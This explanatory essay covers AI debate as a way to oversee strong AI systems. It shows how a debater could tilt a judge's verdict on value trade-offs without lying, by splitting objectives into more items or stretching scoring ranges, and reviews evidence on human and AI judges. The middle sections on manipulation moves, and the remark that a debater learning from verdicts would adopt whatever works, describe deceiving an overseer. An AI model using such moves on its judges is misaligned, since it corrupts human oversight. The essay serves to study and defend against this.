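# Protecting AI debate from debaters who reshape the objectives a judge weighs

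## How does a judge weigh objectives in an AI debate?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than they do, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems on tasks where a person can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one by looking at it. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, so each debater learns to do whatever gets the judge to pick it.

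In an AI debate, both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads everything and names the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The method rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an opponent who spots a flaw has an incentive to point it out. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

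Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start. Two strong opponents steer the debate towards the point that matters most, so the judge only has to assess that point, rather than every argument for and against every destination.

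Complexity theory supplies an analogy. Suppose the judge is an algorithm limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If it checks a single proposed answer, it can handle the class of problems called NP. If it presides over a debate between perfect players, Irving and colleagues show, it can handle the class PSPACE, which includes such things as perfect play in turn-limited Go. (Later protocols extend such guarantees to debaters with limited computing power.)

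Experiments with real judges have had mixed results so far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer gave them no such gain. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.

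### Facts for the debaters, trade-offs for the judge

Those claims were all true or false. The holiday question also involves facts, such as passport times, but it depends partly on whether the traveller prefers warm beaches to cold mountains, which no debater can settle. Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can rank any two destinations, though for many practical questions that ranking is the hard part.

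Suppose a town is choosing between two flood-protection plans. Plan A costs 40 million euros and is expected to lead to 12 serious injuries and the loss of 50 hectares of wetland. Plan B costs 60 million euros, with 10 serious injuries expected and no wetland lost. If the debaters dispute whether Plan A's injury figure should be 12 or 15, the judge can reasonably hope that the debate will expose the false number. But even if they agree on every figure, the judge still has to decide whether preventing two injuries and saving 50 hectares of wetland is worth another 20 million euros, which no further fact about floods can settle.

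Decision analysts, who study choices between conflicting objectives, divide the work in the same way. In the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), subject-matter experts advise on how each option performs and are asked to keep their preferences out of it. The weights come from the "decision stakeholders", the people whose preferences are supposed to count. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, suggests a similar arrangement for publicly useful research projects, in which scientists score the projects and stakeholders' representatives weight the criteria. In a debate, the debaters act as the experts and the judge as the stakeholder, but the debaters are also trying to win.

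Questions about how to weigh objectives are hard to study in debate research because there is no answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. They could measure which debater persuaded the judge, but not how often the judge was right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that debate could make an AI research assistant safe, but they deliberately limit the argument to conceptual and empirical questions and exclude value judgements. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies debate as a training method, also cautions that tasks involving value judgements may behave differently from the ones it tested.

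A verdict is still wrong in one clear sense if it contradicts the judge's own trade-offs. Decision analysis uses this standard. The Government Analysis Function says the method indicates what someone should choose if they are consistent with the preferences they have already stated. Suppose the flood judge would pay 2 million euros to avoid one serious injury and 0.2 million to save one hectare of wetland. These rates are the judge's unit trade-offs. Plan B's advantages are worth 2 × 2 + 50 × 0.2 = 14 million euros but cost 20 million, so Plan A is better by 6 million.

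If this judge favours Plan B after the debate, though no figure has changed and the judge has not changed their mind about those rates, something has gone wrong, even if no one lied. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the general danger that an overseer may verify the right proposition and still adopt an interpretation of the evidence that a debater chose for strategic reasons.

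### The value tree and the additive model

Few judges start with a price per hectare of wetland in mind. Morton cites research in which people were often unsure of their own objectives, even in decisions that mattered a good deal to them. So analysts usually start with a value tree, a diagram that divides an overall goal into objectives and those into sub-objectives. For the flood plans, the goal is a good plan for the town, and the branches are low cost, few injuries and little wetland lost. In the Government Analysis Function's example, the objective "maximise transport connectivity" divides further into road, rail and air. Each branch gets a share of the weight of the branch above it, so the weight of an objective at the tip of the tree is the product of the shares along the path to it.

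The usual way to turn a tree into a verdict is the additive model:

$$V = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is an option's score on objective $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that objective. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) sets out the standard form, in which each $v_i$ runs from 0 at the worst outcome in the range to 1 at the best, and the weights sum to 1. An option's overall score therefore runs from 0, if it has the worst outcome on every objective, to 1, if it has the best on all of them.

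The weights follow from the unit trade-offs, provided that each unit of an objective is worth the same as the next. Call the unit trade-off $t_i$ (in million euros per unit) and the width of the range $R_i$. An option that scores $v_i$ lies $R_i v_i$ units above the worst outcome, and that improvement is worth $t_i R_i v_i$ million euros. Add these amounts over all the objectives and the result is the option's total worth compared with the worst case. To make the best possible option score exactly 1, divide by the worth of improving everything from worst to best. The ranking stays the same, and the weights come out as

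$$w_i = \frac{t_i R_i}{\sum_j t_j R_j}$$

So a weight is proportional to the unit trade-off times the width of the range. For the flood plans, with ranges that just span the two options:

| Objective | Plan A | Plan B | Range, worst to best | Unit trade-off (€m) | Worth of full range (€m) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (€m) | 40 | 60 | 60 to 40 | 1 | 20 | 20/34 = 0.588 |
| Serious injuries | 12 | 10 | 12 to 10 | 2 | 4 | 4/34 = 0.118 |
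| Wetland lost (ha) | 50 | 0 | 50 to 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 10/34 = 0.294 |

Plan A has the best outcome on cost and the worst on the other two objectives, so it scores 0.588. Plan B scores 0.118 + 0.294 = 0.412. The gap is 6/34 of a point. A full point represents 34 million euros, so the gap is 6 million euros, as before.

The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping cost out of the tree and comparing it with the weighted benefits afterwards. Both methods give the same answer here because the judge has a fixed exchange rate between money and everything else, and 14 million euros of benefits don't justify 20 million of extra cost.

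### Why a weight depends on its range

Injuries have the smallest weight in the table, even though the judge would pay ten times as much to avoid one injury as to save one hectare. The weight is small because the plans differ by only two injuries, and it measures what those two are worth next to 20 million euros and 50 hectares, not how much the judge cares about injuries in general. Morton similarly calls the question of whether saving money or saving lives matters more ill-formed. A well-formed question gives amounts, such as how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. The Government Analysis Function also warns that people give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even though the worst and best options may barely differ on it.

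Analysts therefore ask judges to compare "swings", each of which moves one objective from its worst level to its best. In Morton's version, a fairy godmother offers to improve a house that is as bad as possible in every respect, and asks the buyer which improvement should come first. The flood judge would start with a plan that costs 60 million euros, causes 12 injuries and loses 50 hectares of wetland. Cutting the cost to 40 million is the most valuable change. Saving the wetland is worth half as much, and avoiding two injuries a fifth as much. Dividing the ratios 1, 0.5 and 0.2 by their sum, 1.7, gives the true weights of 0.588, 0.294 and 0.118 again, and the judge never has to name a price per hectare.

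If the range changes, the weights must change too. Suppose someone scores injuries from 20 down to 0 instead of from 12 down to 10. The full range is now worth 40 million euros rather than 4 million, and the total rises from 34 to 70 million. The weight of injuries therefore jumps from 0.118 to 0.571, even though the judge cares about each injury exactly as much as before. Plan A now scores 0.4 on injuries and Plan B scores 0.5, because both are near the middle of the longer scale. Plan A wins by 0.514 to 0.429, and the gap of 6/70 is still worth 6 million.

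Fischer, in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, states the general principle that a wider range calls for a greater weight, other things being equal. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the correction for scores that rise in a straight line. The old weight is multiplied by the new range's width divided by the old range's width, and all the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1.

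He also gives an example of what happens without this correction. A buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 compares three cars that cost 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars. The 200-dollar difference is stretched over the full scale, so the cheapest car earns 7 points out of 10 from price and wins easily, though it is no better than either rival on anything else. When the weight is corrected for the small difference in price, it falls to about 0.18, and the most expensive car, which is best on everything but price, comes out far ahead. A debater who can choose the range may try to cause this error on purpose, which is called range manipulation.

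### When adding up the scores is legitimate

The true weights exist only if the judge's preferences fit the additive model. Smith and Dyer explain that, with three or more objectives, the preferences fit if and only if the objectives are mutually preferentially independent. This means the judge's trade-offs among any group of objectives don't depend on the levels of the others. In the flood case, the judge must put the same price on a hectare whether 10 people get hurt or 12. If the condition holds, the normalised model is unique, so there is only one correct set of weights for a given tree and ranges.

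It can easily fail. One of Morton's house buyers wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but once she has the park she cares much less about the pool. Scoring the two separately would overrate a house that has both. His remedy is to replace them with what she really wants, a place to exercise. In other cases, no regrouping of the objectives helps. Health economists multiply years of life by quality of life, because a sum would give credit for perfect health that lasts no time. The Government Analysis Function treats "it depends" as a warning sign when someone is asked for a trade-off. If the flood judge says the price of a hectare depends on the number of injuries, there is no single weight for a debater to respect or distort.

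*Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, 2026) lists a second, subtler condition, which concerns the scores. Under difference independence, how much better one level of an objective is than another must not depend on the other objectives. Smith and Dyer show why this matters with a person who values quality of life, length of life and consumption by multiplying them together. Asked for the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, this person would naturally say 0.6. The midpoint that makes an additive model work is about 0.45, and finding it means comparing each improvement with years of life given up. A model built on answers like 0.6 may rank the options wrongly, even though a correct additive model exists. The flood example avoids this error because the judge prices everything in euros at a constant rate, but a judge who scores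 each objective in isolation could make it.

The objectives also have to cover everything the judge cares about without counting anything twice. Suppose a debater adds "loss of habitat for wading birds" to the flood tree, but the habitat is the same 50 hectares that the judge has already priced at 10 million euros. If the judge gives the new objective another 10 million, the total rises to 44 million. Plan B now scores 24/44, or 0.545, against Plan A's 0.455, so the verdict flips even though both objectives are real and every figure is accurate. If the judge instead divided the original 10 million between habitat and the wetland's other benefits, Plan A would still win. A debater who uses this move, called splitting, relies on the judge not dividing the original value.

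## How can a debater change the verdict without changing a fact?

Splitting and range manipulation both work on judges who adjust their weights too little, or not at all, when the list of objectives or the scale changes. The figures for the flood plans and the price the judge would put on a hectare of wetland stay the same.

### Splitting an objective

Suppose the judge begins by giving every item on the list an equal share of the weight, then adjusts towards their real priorities but stops too soon. Psychologists call this anchoring. A simple formula describes it:

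$$\text{stated weight} = (1-k)\times\text{true weight} + \frac{k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items on the list, and $k$ is the strength of the pull towards equal weights. At $k = 0$ the judge states the true weights, and at $k = 1$ every item gets the same weight. The figures below use $k = 0.3$, an illustrative value rather than a measured one.

With the original three objectives, each gets 70% of its true weight plus 0.1. The weight of cost falls from 0.588 to 0.512. Plan A's score equals that weight, so Plan A still wins narrowly.

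Plan B's debater proposes to replace "wetland lost" with three items: birds, fish and water quality. Plan B is better on all three. The list now has five items, so the equal share of each falls to 0.06, but the wetland gets three of these shares. The weight on cost drops to 0.472 and Plan B wins. Plan A's debater can respond by splitting cost into construction, maintenance and land purchase. Cost then gets three of seven equal shares, its weight rises to 0.540, and Plan A wins again.

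| List in front of the judge | Items | Cost | Injuries | Wetland | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 3 | 0.588 | 0.118 | 0.294 | A |
| Original list, k = 0.3 | 3 | 0.512 | 0.182 | 0.306 | A |
| Wetland in three parts | 5 | 0.472 | 0.142 | 0.386 | B |
| Wetland and cost in three parts each | 7 | 0.540 | 0.125 | 0.334 | A |

For a given $k$, the verdict depends on what share of the list favours each plan. At $k = 0.3$, Plan A wins if cost items make up more than about 29% of the list. Plan A therefore wins with one cost item in three but loses with one in four, so Plan B's debater could have won by splitting the wetland into two parts. If both sides keep splitting, the weight of cost can fall anywhere between 0.412 and 0.712, depending on who adds more items.

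Whether splitting works also depends on $k$, the strength of the pull. If $k$ is below 0.15, Plan B's debater can't win by splitting the wetland, however long the list gets. If $k$ is above about 0.35, Plan B wins on the original list without any split. The three-way split changes the verdict only when $k$ is between about 0.23 and 0.35.

Close decisions are the easiest to overturn. If Plan B cost 70 million euros instead of 60 million, its debater would have to split the wetland into 12 parts to win at $k = 0.3$, and even an inattentive judge might question a list that long.

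### Stretching a range

The example of the range move uses the original three objectives and a judge who states the true weights. Plan B's debater truthfully points out that the town could spend anything from nothing to 100 million euros on flood protection, and proposes to score cost on that scale. Plan A, at 40 million, now scores 0.6 on cost, and Plan B, at 60 million, scores 0.4. The 20-million gap between them now covers a fifth of the scale instead of all of it.

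If the judge keeps the old weights, Plan A scores 0.588 × 0.6 = 0.353, and Plan B wins with 0.588 × 0.4 + 0.118 + 0.294 = 0.647. Correcting the weights for the wider range gives 100/114 for cost, 4/114 for injuries and 10/114 for wetland. Plan A then wins by 60/114 to 54/114, a gap still worth 6 million euros.

By keeping the old weights on the new scale, the judge acts as if a hectare of wetland were worth 1 million euros and avoiding a serious injury 10 million. Both prices are five times what the judge would actually pay.

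A judge who only partly corrects for the change in scale may still reach the wrong verdict. The old full cost scale was worth 20 million euros, and the judge should treat the new one as worth 100 million. Plan A wins only if the judge treats it as worth more than 70 million, so the judge has to make more than five-eighths of the required adjustment.

Plan A's debater can also stretch scales. Suppose they score wetland loss from 0 to 500 hectares, the area of the whole estuary, and injuries from 0 to 20. Plan B's advantages on those two objectives now each cover only a tenth of the scale. If the judge keeps the old weights, these advantages add up to 0.041, compared with 0.118 for Plan A's advantage on cost, so Plan A wins.

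*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns analysts about this dependence on the scoring scales. Something similar can happen even when no one is trying to manipulate anyone. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes a wind-farm study in which public acceptance varied by only one point on a ten-point scale. One stakeholder gave that point seven times the weight of a 117-million-euro difference in investment costs.

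### Do people overweight what someone has split?

The arithmetic only matters if real judges make these mistakes. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports the classic splitting experiment. Participants weighted the same three objectives, spelled out in three, four, five or six items. They gave significantly more weight to the objectives spelled out in more detail. This happened with several ways of asking for weights, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements of whole options.

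Marttunen and colleagues found five later experiments on splitting, and all five reported a difference between split and unsplit weights. The bias sometimes appeared even after the researchers had told people to avoid it. Most participants in this literature were students making hypothetical decisions. This could skew the results in either direction, because students may not care much about the outcome but are also better with numbers than most people.

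*The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested whether instruction and training could remove the bias in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Most of the students in the study avoided the bias, but nearly all of the local residents, who had a stake in the decision, showed it. The total weight the residents gave a group of items grew in proportion to the number of items in it. In the anchoring formula, that would take a $k$ close to 1, far above the 0.3 in the flood example.

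These experiments measured weights, but a debater wants to change the verdict. Guhling and Römeis (2026) measured choices directly in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, with 400 participants and real money. Each participant chose between two gambles laid out in a table, with one column for each event. The researchers split the column for the event in which the safer gamble paid better into several columns with the same payoffs and the same total probability. One split raised the share choosing the safer gamble by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added 6 or 7 points more, and further splits added little.

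Their model of the choice includes an equal share for each column, the same $1/n$ term as in the anchoring formula. The formula also predicts that each further split adds less weight. At $k = 0.3$, cutting the wetland into two parts raises its total weight by 0.05, a third part adds 0.03 and a fourth adds 0.02.

Position also mattered. When Guhling and Römeis moved some of the new columns to the far right of the table, the effect shrank by roughly 9 points, so a debater who writes the list may gain something from choosing its order. But gambles with stated probabilities are very different from flood plans, and the 19.5 points shouldn't be read as a forecast for debates.

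Splitting also gains little when people weight the main objectives first and then divide each objective's weight among its parts. Analysts usually use this two-stage method in practice, but in all of the experiments that established the bias, people weighted every item on one flat list. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, nearly all of which used the two-stage method. They compared the largest and smallest branches of lopsided value trees, using 103 sets of weights. In 71% of the sets, the average item in the smallest branch got more weight than the average item in the largest. In about a third of them, the two branches had roughly equal totals, as if the number of parts made no difference.

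A judge who works this way would weight "wetland" before looking at birds, fish and water quality, so splitting it into those three would achieve little. But Plan B's debater could present the three as main objectives alongside cost and safety. Marttunen and colleagues cite experiments in which an objective received more weight when it was placed higher in the tree.

### Do people adjust when the range changes?

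Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges of outcomes and checked whether people changed their weights to match. People adjusted their weights, but by less than the theory requires, with both methods tested. The shortfall was larger when people compared the importance of objectives directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression.

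In Fischer's two experiments, reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the range had no detectable effect on people's weights when they simply rated how important each objective was. When either of two other methods showed people the amounts, their weights responded more to the range, but still less than they should have. A judge who answers "how important is cost?" is therefore much like the judge in the flood example who keeps the old weights.

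In most AI debates, though, the judge picks a winner without stating any weights, so experiments on choices are more relevant than experiments on weights. The evidence from experiments on choices is conflicting.

Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, offered people a better version of a product, a cheaper version or nothing. The 20 products included boxes of 300 or 100 chocolate truffles, and some participants had one of their decisions carried out with real money. People bought more when a price increase widened the range of prices. If they had valued each option on its own merits, raising a price could only have reduced the number of purchases. A very expensive large box seems to make the price of the small one look minor. Somerville estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay around 17% more.

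This suggests a subtler form of the range move, in which Plan B's debater mentions a 100-million-euro plan that nobody supports instead of proposing a new scale. The extra 20 million for Plan B may then look small. Somerville also proves that, in his model, the range can't alter a choice between two options that differ only in price and quality. With only two options, the range of prices is the difference between them, so someone has to bring in another option to widen it.

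But widening a range can also have the opposite effect. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. The study compared how people ranked a contract that paid £2.20 for nine counting tasks against one that paid £2.70 for twelve. The other two contracts widened either the range of pay or the range of work. When the contracts involved only pay and one kind of task, it made no difference which range was wider. The nine-task contract was preferred by 47.3% of people when the pay range was wide and 48.1% when the work range was wide.

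The researchers then added two more kinds of task to every contract. Now 30.5% of people preferred the lighter contract when the range of pay was wide, compared with 43.4% when the range of work was wide. A wide range of pay made people care more about pay. Time pressure had a similar effect, of 9.5 points, even in the simple version with one kind of task.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people with too much to consider focus on whatever varies most. If flood judges do the same, stretching the cost scale would draw attention to cost and help Plan A, the opposite of what Plan B's debater wants. A judge reading a long debate about many objectives seems closer to the people facing complicated contracts than to Somerville's shoppers. Stretching the scale therefore looks risky for the debater when the judge simply picks a winner. It is more dependable when the judge states weights and someone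 calculates the scores from them.

### Why the weights go wrong

Researchers disagree about why splitting changes weights. Weber and colleagues thought that objectives described in more detail stand out and come to mind more easily. Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, attributed the bias to anchoring on equal weights. They found support for this among employees of an electric utility, whose weights they also tried to correct.

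Some further evidence for anchoring comes from tasks where researchers know the correct weights. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports that in one earlier experiment of this kind, people gave too much weight to the less important objectives and too little to the more important ones, which is the pattern the formula produces. The paper's own experiment, with 336 participants, found another kind of anchoring, in which the weights depended on which objective served as the reference point for the questions.

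Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that the early studies drew their conclusions from weights averaged over large groups. An average may describe nobody in the group. Averaging alone also pulls weights towards equality. If half of a group cares mostly about cost and the other half mostly about wetland, the average weights look balanced even though no member's weights are.

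*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports data from a group whose average weight for one branch rose from about one half to 0.64 when participants weighted its four parts separately. But one member was almost perfectly consistent, giving the branch 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 when its parts were weighted separately.

Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen then looked at individuals in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001). They found the biases there too, but less uniform than the averages had suggested. Splitting an objective raised its weight for some people and lowered it for others.

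Their explanation is that people's numbers mostly express a ranking. Someone who gives one objective 20 points and another 10 may only mean that the first matters more, but the analyst takes it to mean that the first matters twice as much. Pöyhönen noticed that people pick convenient numbers near the one the method starts with. The same person might give four objectives 10, 20, 40 and 70 points when the method starts at 10, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 when it starts at 100. The ranking is the same, but after the analyst divides each number by the total to make the weights sum to 1, the top objective gets 0.50 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

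The flood plans show how this could make splitting work in either direction. The judge ranks cost first, the wetland second and injuries third. After the split, each part of the wetland is worth less than avoiding the two injuries, so the order becomes cost, injuries, birds, fish, water quality.

- A judge who uses even steps gives the original list 30, 20 and 10 points, so wetland gets a third of the weight. The new list gets 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the three wetland items together get 0.40. A tie between the plans becomes a clear win for Plan B.
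- A judge who doubles at each step gives the original list 40, 20 and 10, so wetland gets 0.29. The new list gets 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10, and wetland falls to 0.23. Plan A wins both times, and the split has weakened the very objective it was supposed to strengthen.

Pöyhönen proposes that ranking could also explain the range errors. If cost comes first on a scale of 40 to 60 million euros, it still comes first on a scale of 0 to 100 million, so a judge who reports only the order has no reason to change any of the weights.

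Marttunen and colleagues looked for signs that people give objectives equal weights in real decisions and found none. The lowest weight for a main objective was more than 0.8 times the highest in only 5% of 96 sets of weights. This result is evidence against a very strong pull towards equal weights, but not against a moderate one. With $k = 0.3$, the lowest weight in the original flood list is still only 0.36 times the highest.

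The two explanations imply different strategies for a debater. If judges anchor on equal weights, splitting a favourable objective always helps. If they report rankings, whether splitting helps depends on where the parts land in the order and which numbers the judge likes to use. A debater who learns from many verdicts doesn't need to know which explanation is right, since a move that works on most judges will raise its win rate even if it backfires on some.

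### When a split is legitimate

A split can help the judge, because people often leave out things they care about. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, count the omission of important objectives among the biases that are difficult to correct. One of their remedies is to prompt people for more objectives, as a helpful debater does by mentioning fish.

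Suppose the judge was thinking only of birds when they priced the wetland at 0.2 million euros per hectare. Plan B's debater points out that local fishing depends on young fish that grow up in the wetland. The judge hadn't considered this and raises the price to 0.4 million per hectare. The wetland is now worth 20 million euros, and Plan B's total advantages come to 24 million, more than its extra cost of 20 million. Plan B should win, and the debate has worked as intended. Any price above 0.32 million per hectare would have had the same result.

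In the manipulative version, the judge learns nothing new and would still pay 0.2 million for a hectare, but the weights on the five-item list imply a price of about 0.33 million. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt distinguish cognitive biases, which come from faulty thinking, from motivational biases, which come from wanting a particular result. In a manipulative split, a debater who wants a particular result exploits the judge's faulty thinking.

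An observer who sees only the weights can't tell the two cases apart, because the wetland gains weight in both. Most of the experiments on weights have the same problem. Marttunen and colleagues point out that when two ways of asking give different answers, researchers cannot know which answer reflects what the person wants. Some of Weber and colleagues' participants may have given more weight to a detailed objective because the details reminded them of something. The experiment with gambles is harder to explain this way, since the extra columns contained no new information.

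A single remark can also both inform and mislead the judge. Suppose the point about fish is new to the judge but minor, and raises the price of a hectare only from 0.2 to 0.21 million euros. Plan A should still win, by 5.5 million. With $k = 0.3$, it does win by 0.506 to 0.494 if wetland stays a single item. But if the debater uses the same remark to list birds, fish and water quality separately, Plan A's score drops to 0.466 and Plan B wins.

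## Do the judges used in AI debate fall for such moves?

No published experiment appears to have tested splitting or range manipulation in an AI debate. Carro and colleagues used only questions of fact. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used subjective debates but did not vary how the objectives were divided. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split criteria in rubrics for medical answers, but an AI model graded those answers without any debaters.

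The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from AI models that judge conflicting criteria, people who judge AI debates, and transcripts of AI debates.

### AI judges that count criteria

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces TradeoffBench, a benchmark that tests what AI judges do when criteria conflict and no weights are given. Its example compares two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and uses at most 12 words. Each passes the two criteria that the other fails. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one reasonable set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, and the list of criteria doesn't determine which set to use.

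In the main test, the models didn't have to read any answers. For each of five criteria (correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word), a label told them whether answer A was better, answer B was better, or the two were the same. The models had to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, they had to report that the criteria didn't settle the matter. The instructions explicitly forbade them to invent weights or go by the majority of criteria. (Whether a debate judge should withhold verdicts in this way is a separate question.)

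Six open-weight models took the test, answering directly without reasoning first. All six were right every time when one answer was better overall or the two were equal. But on the 1,345 conflicts they often picked a winner anyway, from 9% of the time for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B to see whether the models would still pick the same answers. Many picks changed. GLM-4-9B, for example, chose the same position both times in 766 of the conflicts, so it chose opposite answers. Across the models, 577 picks stayed with the same answer, and in every case it was the one that was better on more criteria. In the 518 conflicts where each answer was better on the same number of criteria, no model picked the same answer both times.

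The 577 stable picks are only about a quarter of the 2,233 winners that the models wrongly named in the original order, and they aren't independent, because the same conflicts recur across models. Even so, if these models were weighing the criteria in some other way, it would be a strange coincidence for every stable pick to match the count and for none to occur on ties. Pan and colleagues say that the pattern describes the verdicts and doesn't identify the mechanism inside the models.

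A judge that counts criteria is an easy target for splitting. Suppose such a judge reads the flood plans. Plan A is better on cost, while Plan B is better on injuries and wetland, so Plan B wins by 2 to 1. Plan A's debater splits cost into construction, maintenance and land purchase, and Plan A wins by 3 to 2. Plan B's debater splits the wetland into birds, fish and water quality, and Plan B wins by 4 to 3. (Splitting cost into only two parts would have tied the original count.)

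In the anchoring formula, this judge has a $k$ of 1, so every new item counts as a full vote, however little it is worth. The decision doesn't need to be close either, since the tally would be the same even if Plan B cost 700 million euros.

But Pan and colleagues never split a criterion, so they didn't observe this. Their labels also left out amounts, so a model that picked a winner had little to go on except the number of criteria. A judge in the flood example sees 20 million euros next to two injuries, and may well respond to the difference in size.

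### Does reasoning solve the problem?

When the models worked from labels, reasoning almost stopped them from following the majority. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning switched on, using every possible combination of the five labels. The models named a winner against the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. With reasoning switched off, the same models again made stable picks that followed the majority.

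Those prompts stated the rule for resolving conflicts, but a debate judge may not have one. Pan and colleagues came closer to that situation when they gave the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol the text of the answers. They showed it 200 conflicts, each in both orders, for 400 presentations. It never named a winner under the explicit rule, but it named one 176 times when the instructions left the trade-offs open. In 119 of those 176 cases, or 29.8% of the 400, it didn't state the trade-off its verdict depended on. Misreading the answers can't explain this, because the model's own assessment of the criteria showed a conflict in every case. But the required answer format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

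The flood judge has to choose a plan, and any choice implies a trade-off between objectives. If the judge doesn't state the weights behind that choice, the opposing debater can't dispute them, and an observer can't check whether a split has changed them.

GPT-6.1-sol stated the trade-off more often when it judged open-ended answers that human raters had also compared. It named a winner despite a conflict 36 times, and stated the trade-off in 29 of those cases. Asking an AI judge to explain its decisions may therefore help, although a debater could still have distorted the trade-off that the judge states.

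AI judges also differ in how they weigh objectives. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated the weights behind several models' preferences. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A split that works on one AI judge may fail on another because the second gives the objective less weight.

### The same content in more pieces

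In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested how AI models respond to split evidence, rather than split objectives. They presented the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a question, in the same order, as either one record or four, and measured the probability the model gave to that side's answer. Across four small open-weight models, splitting the record raised that probability by between 10 and 33 percentage points.

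Part of this effect came from formatting, because four records bring extra headers and labels. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which both presentations had six slots and exactly the same length, and only the number of slots containing the evidence differed. The effects were still all in the expected direction, but they shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points.

In another test, the researchers compared four promotional texts about a fictional product, all based on the same facts, with a single record containing the same words. Separating the texts helped the product with three models and hurt it by 4.4 points with the fourth, Mistral-7B. These results resemble the experiment with gambles, in which dividing one of an option's columns drew people to that option. Still, a model that overcounts four reports of one fact won't necessarily give too much weight to a wetland described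 in three parts.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied trade-offs directly in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf in 240 different cases. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and four other features. From the choices, they estimated each model's implied unit trade-offs, meaning how much money it would give up for each feature.

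One feature was access to the hotel club, with breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut these details from the prompt and mentioned only club access, its implied value fell by roughly half for all three models. For Llama, it fell from about 1,870 to 860 Hong Kong dollars a night. They also added a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets over the water to the description of the harbour view, which nearly doubled the view's implied value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two.

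Plan B's debater might get a similar effect by describing the birds, fish and water quality at length, even if "wetland" stayed a single item on the list. But the hotel experiment doesn't separate the effect of length and praise from the effect of information. Breakfast is worth money, so a model has good reason to pay more for the club once it knows that breakfast is included. The same problem came up with the judge who hadn't thought about fish.

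A manipulated verdict is wrong because it contradicts the judge's own trade-offs. A more basic problem is that an AI judge may not have stable ones. With no information about the guest, Gemini valued club access at about 850 Hong Kong dollars. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the estimate rose to more than 92,000. No room cost over 3,200, so this estimate mostly means that price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room.

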